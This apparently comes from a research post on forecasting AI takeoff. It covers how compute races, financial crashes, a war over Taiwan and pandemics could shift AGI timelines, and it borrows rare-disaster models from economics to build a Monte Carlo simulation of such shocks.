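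OpenAI and Anthropic have increased their compute faster than the world as a whole because their revenue and funding have grown quickly, according to Epoch AI. They still need outside money, so a financial crash would hurt them more than Google, which has large profits from advertising. Google also designs its own accelerators. Its partner Broadcom shipped enough of these in the third quarter of 2026 to equal about 2 million H100s, twice as much as in the second quarter, according to Epoch AI. But TSMC makes these chips too, so Google would be much less protected against a war over Taiwan than against a crash.

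The catch-up formula also works for companies, although a company that rents accelerators can lose access to them much faster than they would break. Suppose a developer that depends on investors has three times as much compute as a profitable rival. After a financial crash, the rival's compute still grows by 40% a year.

| Developer that depends on investors | Years until the rival catches up |
|---|---|
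| Loses 20% of its compute each year as rental contracts end | 2.0 |
| Keeps its compute constant | 3.3 |
| Still grows 20% a year | 7.1 |

If the profitable company bought the developer instead, it would gain control of the leading models while the same researchers kept working on them. Amazon and Google already own stakes in Anthropic, and Microsoft owns one in OpenAI.

A crash centred on American companies would probably narrow America's lead over China but is unlikely to reverse it quickly. Heffernan cites a Goldman Sachs projection that the largest American technology companies will make about $764 billion of capital investments in 2026, compared with $102 billion for their Chinese counterparts. If the American figure fell by half, it would still be 3.7 times the Chinese one. Chinese companies also get less computing power for their money when they buy domestic chips. Epoch AI estimates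 that a leading Nvidia chip performs about 3.4 times as many operations per dollar as Huawei's best, assuming Huawei charges about $20,000.

### What a new order would do to takeoff

A rival can catch up without bringing AGI closer. In the 2.2-year example, both countries end up with about 21% less compute than the leader had before the shock. The rival is the first to exceed the leader's original stock, after about 2.6 years. Better algorithms can still advance the frontier before then.

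But the race would be closer, which could make takeoff more dangerous. A developer 13 months ahead can spend six months on safety work and keep its lead, while one three months ahead would fall behind. Anthropic describes one scenario for 2028 in which democracies have a commanding lead and another in which China is competitive near the frontier. It calls for tighter controls on China's access to compute to secure the first. Anthropic would benefit commercially from such controls, but a longer lead gives any leader more time for caution. A leader could also use the extra time to advance faster.

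A war might put governments in charge of AI development. *Taiwan war timelines* warns that if leaders recognised the importance of AGI during a conflict, this would probably lead to secret state projects, attacks on data centres and little room for safety research. If a US government project pooled AI companies' chips, the companies' current ranking would matter much less. China would also gain from pooling, because its compute is scarce, but it would start with far less than the United States. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has only 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data centre.

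## Adding sudden shocks to a takeoff forecast

Economists have been adding sudden shocks to smooth models for half a century, and takeoff modellers can borrow most of their methods. The main change is to make the shocks last, because a chip shortage goes on for months or years, whereas a share price can fall in minutes and then resume its usual movements from the new level.

### Jumps in share prices

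In the early 1970s, the standard formula for valuing options (contracts to buy or sell a share later at a fixed price) assumed that a share price can move only slightly in any short interval. Merton (1976), in *Option Pricing When Underlying Stock Returns Are Discontinuous*, kept these small movements and added occasional leaps, for moments when important news arrives. His equation for a share price S is

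dS/S = (α − λk) dt + σ dZ + dq

The left side is the percentage change in the price over an instant. On the right, α is the average growth rate, σ dZ is the ordinary random fluctuation, and dq is the jump. Jumps happen λ times a year on average, so dq is nearly always zero. When a jump happens, it changes the price by a random percentage whose average is k.

The term λk keeps the long-run average at α. If a share returns 8% a year on average and loses 20% in a jump every ten years, λk is −2%, so the share must return about 10% a year between jumps. This adjustment is easy to misuse in an AI forecast, as discussed below.

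Merton showed that a trader who sold options and hedged them with the old formula would earn slightly more than expected in quiet periods, then lose a comparatively large amount when the price jumped. Assuming larger ordinary fluctuations would not have protected the trader. Similarly, wider input ranges can't replace shocks in a takeoff simulation.

Merton also assumed that jumps arrive independently of each other and of the ordinary movements. This assumption is doubtful for AI, because one shock can trigger another and rapid progress may provoke an attack.

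### Rare disasters in economics

Thomas Rietz used the same idea in 1988 to explain why shares have returned so much more than government bills, a gap of roughly 7% a year across many countries in the twentieth century. Consumption is so stable from year to year that investors would have to be implausibly afraid of small losses to demand that much extra return. Rietz suggested that they feared a rare catastrophe instead.

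Tsai and Wachter (2015) calculate in *Disaster Risk and its Implications for Asset Pricing* that a model without disasters can explain the gap between returns on stocks and safe assets only if investors score about 102 on the usual scale of risk aversion, where economists consider 10 rather high. Adding a 1% yearly chance of losing a quarter of all consumption lowers the required score to 10.5.

Most economists thought Rietz had assumed disasters that were too large and too frequent. To answer them, Barro (2006), in *Rare Disasters and Asset Markets in the Twentieth Century*, counted every fall of at least 15% in output per person in 35 countries over 100 years. He found 60, a rate of 1.7% per country per year. The average fall was 29%, and the worst, in Germany and Greece around the Second World War, was 64%. Of the 60 falls, 24 were at least 30% and ten were at least 45%.

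The two world wars and the Great Depression account for 47 of the 60 falls, so the falls are not 60 independent pieces of evidence. Three worldwide shocks in a century is a rate of 3% a year. Barro left out five slumps that followed wars, because they came mainly from governments buying less as they demobilised.

He also measured the falls against countries' normal growth, which raised the average loss from 29% to 35%. This correction is much larger for AI because the trend is so steep. In the earlier example of a 20-month halt in chip production, the world loses 16% of its compute but ends up 79% below trend.

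Barro treated each disaster as a single instantaneous drop and considered its duration secondary. Critics attacked this assumption in particular, because output fell over four years in the Great Depression. Tsai and Wachter calculate that replacing a 1% chance of a 25% fall with a 4% chance of a 7% fall cuts the extra return on shares from 4.8% to 0.31%, although the expected loss is about the same. They add that the extra return largely recovers if investors know one bad year will lead to another. Julliard and Ghosh (2012), in *Can rare events explain the equity premium puzzle?*, conclude that rare events probably cannot explain it, finding that recorded disasters are too small unless one comes every six to ten years.

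Another objection was that countries often recover from disasters. In *Crises and Recoveries in an Empirical Model of Consumption Disasters*, Nakamura, Steinsson and colleagues (2010) therefore used data on 24 countries to estimate how long disasters last and how far countries recover. A disaster takes about six years on average to reach its lowest point. Consumption falls by about 30%, and roughly half of that loss is later reversed. Their model explains the extra return on shares over safe assets with a risk aversion of 6.4. At the same risk aversion, a model with no disasters gives a tenth of that extra return, and one with instantaneous, permanent disasters gives ten times as much.

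The economists' quarrel shows how badly a model can go wrong if it leaves out the duration of a shock and the recovery afterwards.

Later models let the risk of disaster change over time. Wachter's *Can Time-Varying Risk of Rare Disasters Explain Aggregate Stock Market Volatility?* uses a disaster probability that rises and falls, which makes share prices swing even in years without a disaster. AI investment could behave the same way. If investors came to think a war over Taiwan was twice as likely, they might cut funding for new chip plants there long before any fighting began.

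A record without disasters rules out frequent disasters but not rare ones. Tsai and Wachter point out that if disasters had a 10% yearly probability, the United States would have had only a 0.1% chance of avoiding them for the 65 years after the Second World War. The record of modern AI training covers only about 15 years, and a war with a hazard rate of 4% a year would have a 55% chance of not occurring in that time.

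### One AI forecast with odds for shocks

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders seem to be the only AI forecasters who have published separate odds for war, pandemic and depression and included them in their result. They multiply the probabilities of ten conditions, three of which concern shocks, and estimate a 0.4% chance of AGI by 2043 under the demanding definition given earlier.

| Shock | How they estimate the chance that it delays AGI past the deadline | Chance of avoiding such a delay |
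|---|---|---|
| War | 40% chance of a severe war × 75% chance that it delays AGI long enough | 70% |
| Pandemic | 5% for a natural one and 5% for an engineered one | 90% |
| Depression | 10% chance of a depression × 50% chance that it delays AGI long enough | 95% |
| All three | | 60% |

Shocks therefore cut their result by a factor of only 1.7, from 0.67% to 0.4%. Their 16% chance that running AGI becomes cheap enough cuts the result by a factor of six. Nearly all of their pessimism is about technology, manufacturing and regulation.

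They based the war figure on other people's forecasts. On their own, they would have put the odds at perhaps 30% for a Chinese attack on Taiwan and 10% for a global war. They settled on 40% for a severe war of any kind, partly because AI progress would give rivals a reason to attack. The depression figure comes from one event, the Great Depression, in about 200 years of American history. They chose the Depression because American patent applications fell by more than 40% and didn't regain their old peak until the 1960s.

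These percentages depend heavily on the deadline. When Allyn-Feuer and Sanders repeat the exercise for 2100, the chances of avoiding a long enough delay rise to 90%, 95% and 98%, even though shocks have more time to happen, because a 20-year delay would still leave decades to spare. They also warn that anyone who expects AGI within five or ten years should substantially reduce their odds of derailment. A forecaster with a median of 2030 therefore can't use the 70% unchanged, but the underlying rate is easier to reuse. A 40% chance over about 20 years is a hazard rate of 2.6% a year, well below the 4% used earlier for an invasion of Taiwan alone.

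Multiplying ten probabilities almost always gives a small result, as the two forecasters acknowledge. The method is valid only if each probability assumes that all the earlier conditions have been met. Critics argued that the war estimate breaks this rule, because one of the earlier conditions is a massive expansion of chip production. After that expansion, Taiwan would probably make a smaller share of the chips, and losing its production would do less harm. The forecasters called this a great criticism and conceded that they might have relied too much on where chips are made today.

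Critics also asked when the shocks were supposed to happen. If the technical conditions are so hard that they would be met only just before 2043, a war would have almost no time to interfere afterwards. The reply was that shocks can also come earlier. The 60% is the chance that no shock prevents AGI by 2043 in a world that would otherwise have reached it. This definition is sensible, and a simulation can use it directly by drawing the path without shocks first and then drawing the shocks.

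The most damaging criticism was that the forecast includes shocks that would slow AI down but none that would speed it up, such as a government race to build it, an investment boom, or a scientific breakthrough by an early and expensive AGI. If each of these three had a 5% chance of bringing AGI forward to before 2043, the forecast probability would rise from 0.4% to about 14%. Even at 1% each, it would be about 3%. These percentages are only examples, and a path that would otherwise miss the deadline by decades would need an enormous boost to meet it. But the two forecasters agreed that including such events is reasonable and gives much higher numbers.

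Barro could leave out favourable shocks because an unexpected gain matters much less to investors than an equally large loss. A takeoff forecast needs to include them, because a one-year speedup moves the predicted date as far as a one-year delay. A model of how war affects AI should therefore include some runs in which a state programme pools chips and briefly speeds up research.

### Building the simulation

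A modeller can add shocks to any of the existing takeoff models without rewriting its equations.

1. Draw the usual inputs, such as the difficulty of finding better algorithms, and run the model without shocks. This gives the smooth path.
2. Draw the shock rates, because they are uncertain too, and then the dates on which shocks strike.
3. For each shock, draw its type, size, duration and degree of recovery.
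4. Run the model again with the same inputs, changing whatever the shock affects from the date it strikes.
5. Let the equations run on to the end, so that a loss of chips slows research, and slower research delays the next improvement.
6. Record the date of each milestone and the length of takeoff, with and without the shocks.
7. Repeat thousands of times.

To draw the date of a shock, the modeller takes a random number u between 0 and 1 and calculates the waiting time

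t = −ln(u) / h

where h is the hazard rate. For example, the four shocks in the earlier table of working rates have a combined rate of 10.85% a year. If u is 0.70, the first shock strikes after 3.3 years. A second random number decides its type. An invasion of Taiwan makes up 4 of the 10.85 percentage points, so it gets the numbers from 0 to 0.37, and the other shocks share the rest. If the second number is 0.20, the shock is an invasion.

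Suppose that, in further draws, the plants survive and deliveries stop for 20 months. With the attrition and doubling time used earlier, compute ends up 22.5 months behind its old path. A milestone that was due after five years and depended only on compute would arrive after about 6.9 years. In a full model it would arrive somewhat sooner, because researchers would keep improving algorithms during the halt. The next random number, 0.40, puts the following shock 8.4 years after the first, too late to affect the milestone.

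A model can set how long a shock lasts by randomly drawing each year whether it continues. Nakamura and colleagues estimate that a country in a disaster has an 83.5% chance of still being in it a year later, which gives an average length of six years and a median of four. They also split each loss into a part that fades after the disaster and a part that is permanent. In a takeoff model, an order backlog that factories later clear would be a temporary loss, and a destroyed plant would be a mostly permanent one.

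Changing the right input matters as much as drawing the right date. Merton's jumps change the level of a price, but most AI shocks reduce growth for a while:

growth with shock = growth without shock × (1 − share lost)

Only physical destruction, such as the bombing of a data centre, immediately lowers the level of compute. In the model, a war over Taiwan should cap the number of new accelerators, a crash should cut spending, and a government halt should stop research while chips keep arriving. If the modeller applied all three as the same percentage cut in effective compute, the simulation would leave out the catch-up after a research halt and get the length of takeoff wrong.

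Running each draw twice, with and without shocks, shows how much delay the shocks caused in that run. Comparing two separate batches of runs is less precise, because a batch can be slow by chance. Rare shocks also need many runs. A great-power war outside Taiwan, with a probability of 0.6% a year, would occur in only about 240 of 10,000 runs if the milestone is four years away. That is enough to estimate the average delay from such a war, but not to study its combinations with other shocks.

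### Linked shocks and rising hazards

Nakamura and colleagues also provide a simple way to link shocks. In their model, a worldwide disaster has a 3.7% chance of beginning each year. When one begins, each country has a 62.3% chance of entering a disaster. In other years, that chance is only 0.6%.

A takeoff model could treat an invasion of Taiwan like the worldwide disaster. Suppose four in five invasions would halve American share prices. An annual invasion rate of 4% then adds 3.2 percentage points to the annual rate of such crashes. None of the three postwar crashes followed an invasion of Taiwan, so the historical rate of 3.75% covers only other causes, and the two rates add up to about 7%. The chance of at least one crash in ten years rises from 31% to 50%.

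A modeller can represent shocks that trigger others later by raising the hazard rate for a time after each event. Economists call this a self-exciting process. If a war raised the hazard rate of a banking crisis by 20 percentage points for one year, it would have an 18% chance of causing one in that year. The modeller then has to draw events in date order, since each can change the odds of the next.

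If a shock's hazard rate depends on AI capability, the modeller can't calculate the waiting time in advance, because the rate changes as the simulation runs. Instead, the simulation adds up the hazard month by month, and the shock occurs when the total reaches −ln(u), where u is a random number drawn once, uniformly between 0 and 1.

Suppose u is 0.80, so the shock strikes when the accumulated hazard reaches 0.223. The background hazard is 2% a year, and AI adds 20 percentage points once it becomes capable enough to alarm rivals. If AI reaches that level after two years, the accumulated hazard is 0.04 by then. It grows by 0.22 a year afterward, so the shock strikes 2.8 years from the start. On a slower path, where AI takes four years to reach that level, the same u gives a shock after 4.7 years.

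The shock also changes the hazard of later shocks. If a chip shortage freezes AI at the alarming level for two years, and the danger comes from that level itself, the extra hazard of 20 percentage points a year gives a 33% chance of a second shock during the freeze. If the danger comes from each new advance, the freeze adds no risk. Drawing all the shock dates before running the model would miss this difference.

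### How far the dates move

A small case is easy to work out by hand. Suppose a milestone is exactly four years away on the smooth path, shocks have a hazard rate of 5% a year, and each one causes a delay of two years. The chance of no shock in four years is

exp(−0.05 × 4) = 82%

The milestone arrives on time in 82% of runs, so the median stays at four years. An average of 0.2 shocks per run adds an average delay of 0.4 years, which raises the mean to 4.4 years. The 90th percentile, the time by which nine runs out of ten have reached the milestone, rises from four years to six.

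The table repeats the calculation for other dates, counting only shocks that strike before the original date.

| Years to the milestone without shocks | Chance of no delay | Median | Mean | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% | 2 | 2.2 | 2 |
| 4 | 82% | 4 | 4.4 | 6 |
| 8 | 67% | 8 | 8.8 | 10 |
| 15 | 47% | 17 | 16.5 | 19 |
| 20 | 37% | 22 | 22 | 24 |

The median moves only when the chance of at least one shock exceeds 50%. That chance reaches 50% after ln 2 / 0.05, or about 14 years, at a rate of 5% a year, and after about 6.4 years at the combined rate of 10.85%.

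The median moves so little partly because the example gives the milestone an exact date. In a real forecast, the date without shocks is uncertain too. If it were equally likely to fall anywhere between two and six years from now, the same shocks would move the median from 4 to 4.3 years and the 90th percentile from 5.6 to 6.4. The mean would still rise from 4 to 4.4.

Percentiles can also miss the worst outcomes. Suppose each shock is equally likely to delay takeoff by half a year or three and a half years, so the average delay is still two years. With the exact four-year date, the mean remains 4.4 years, but the 90th percentile drops from 6 years to 4.5, which makes the risk look milder. The 95th percentile rises from 6 to 7.5. A forecaster who publishes only the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles could leave out most of the effect of a destructive war.

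Real shocks also cause very different delays. The next table uses the working rates from the earlier section. It assumes rough delays of two years for an invasion, one year for a crash or another great-power war, and five weeks for a pandemic, in line with the earlier examples. The milestone is again four years away.

| Shock | Annual rate | Delay if it happens | Average delay over all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
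| Chinese invasion of Taiwan | 4% | 2 years | 3.8 months |
| American share prices fall by about half | 3.75% | 1 year | 1.8 months |
| Great-power war elsewhere | 0.6% | 1 year | 0.3 months |
| Pandemic with at least COVID-19's death toll | 2.5% | 5 weeks | 0.1 months |
| Total | 10.85% | | 6.0 months |

Invasions make up little more than a third of the shocks but cause nearly two-thirds of the average delay. If half of them destroyed the plants and caused delays of six years instead of two, the average delay from all shocks would rise from 6 months to almost 10. Better evidence about whether the plants would survive would therefore help a forecaster far more than a more exact pandemic rate.

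A fixed delay can overstate the effect of shocks that strike just before the milestone. If chip deliveries stop a few months before AGI is due, developers can often finish with the chips they have. In the first example, if shocks in the final year delay AGI by one year instead of two, the average delay falls from 0.4 years to 0.35. The calculation also leaves out further shocks that could strike during the delay. Counting those raises the mean from 4.40 to 4.44 years. A simulation accounts for both effects automatically.

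A forecast needs to record the length of takeoff separately, because the AGI date alone would not distinguish a shock before takeoff from one during it. A halt in chip supply that ends well before takeoff begins delays both the start and end of takeoff, so the length may hardly change. If the halt comes during takeoff, only the end is delayed and takeoff lasts longer.

### What past trends already contain

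Measured growth rates already include the effects of COVID-19 and the smaller shocks of the past 15 years. A modeller who extrapolates those rates and then adds more shocks of the same kind counts their effects twice.

Merton's adjustment corrects for this by setting growth between shocks slightly above the measured average, so that growth including shocks matches the record. The correction is small for the shocks AI has been through. Suppose disruptions delayed progress by two months over ten years. Growth between them was then about 1.7% faster than the average, and using the faster rate would move a milestone forecast for four years from now less than a month earlier.

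The same adjustment would be a mistake for a war over Taiwan. The record contains no such war, so the measured trend already describes growth without one, and the modeller can add the war without correcting the trend. Copying Merton's equation with α set to the measured trend would speed up growth in peaceful years to offset wars that never slowed the trend. With a 4% yearly chance of a two-year delay, growth without a war would be 8% too fast, and every run without a war would reach the four-year milestone after 3.7 years.

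Tsai and Wachter describe the equivalent problem in finance. Average returns from a period without disasters are higher than investors should expect in the long run, because the sample leaves out the losses. AI growth rates from a period without a great-power war have the same bias if a forecaster treats them as an average over all possible outcomes.

A forecast can also count shocks twice if human judgments behind it already allow for them. When forecasters push back a model's dates by hand for unknown unknowns, part of that adjustment may cover wars and crashes, so it should shrink once the model includes them. Published odds of an invasion may likewise include AI's effect on Chinese decisions, because people who forecast on Metaculus know about AI. Adding the full AI-related hazard to those odds would then exaggerate the risk. A modeller can avoid this by treating the published odds as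 the total and deciding how much of it comes from AI.

Short safety pauses like those of 2026 can enter the model as shocks or as slower average growth, but not as both.

### One forecast or several

After the simulation, the forecaster can publish a single distribution of dates that includes the shocks, or separate distributions with and without them. Most readers want to know when AGI will arrive, which the single distribution estimates. It is also the only version that anyone can check directly against events.

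But a reader who thinks an invasion is twice as likely as the forecaster does can't correct a blended forecast. The AI Futures Project avoids this problem by assuming full speed. Reporting the results separately makes the correction quick. In the four-year example, doubling the hazard rate to 10% lowers the chance of no delay from 82% to 67% and raises the mean from 4.4 years to 4.8.

However, a separate forecast without shocks will be too early if it uses only the simulated runs in which no shock happened to strike before AGI. Those runs include too many fast paths, because a fast path leaves less time for a shock. Suppose the smooth path is equally likely to take two years or ten, with a mean of six, and shocks arrive at a rate of 5% a year. A two-year path has a 90% chance of avoiding a shock, and a ten-year path has a 61% chance. Fast paths then make up 60% of the runs without a shock,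 and the mean time to AGI in those runs is 5.2 years instead of six, which a reader would wrongly take to mean that the technology itself was moving faster.

The forecast without shocks should instead come from runs with the shocks switched off, which the first step of the procedure above already produces. The forecast with a shock should specify the shock and when it strikes, such as an invasion of Taiwan in 2028 that stops deliveries for 20 months. Conditioning on "at least one shock before AGI" is much less useful, because it mixes short pandemics with long wars and overrepresents slow paths, which leave more time for a shock to occur.

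A takeoff forecast is probably most useful when it presents a forecast without shocks, a short list of specific shocks with their yearly rates and the delay each typically causes, and the distribution that combines the two. Readers can then replace any rate they disagree with, and the forecaster can update the odds of a war without reconsidering how fast algorithms improve.
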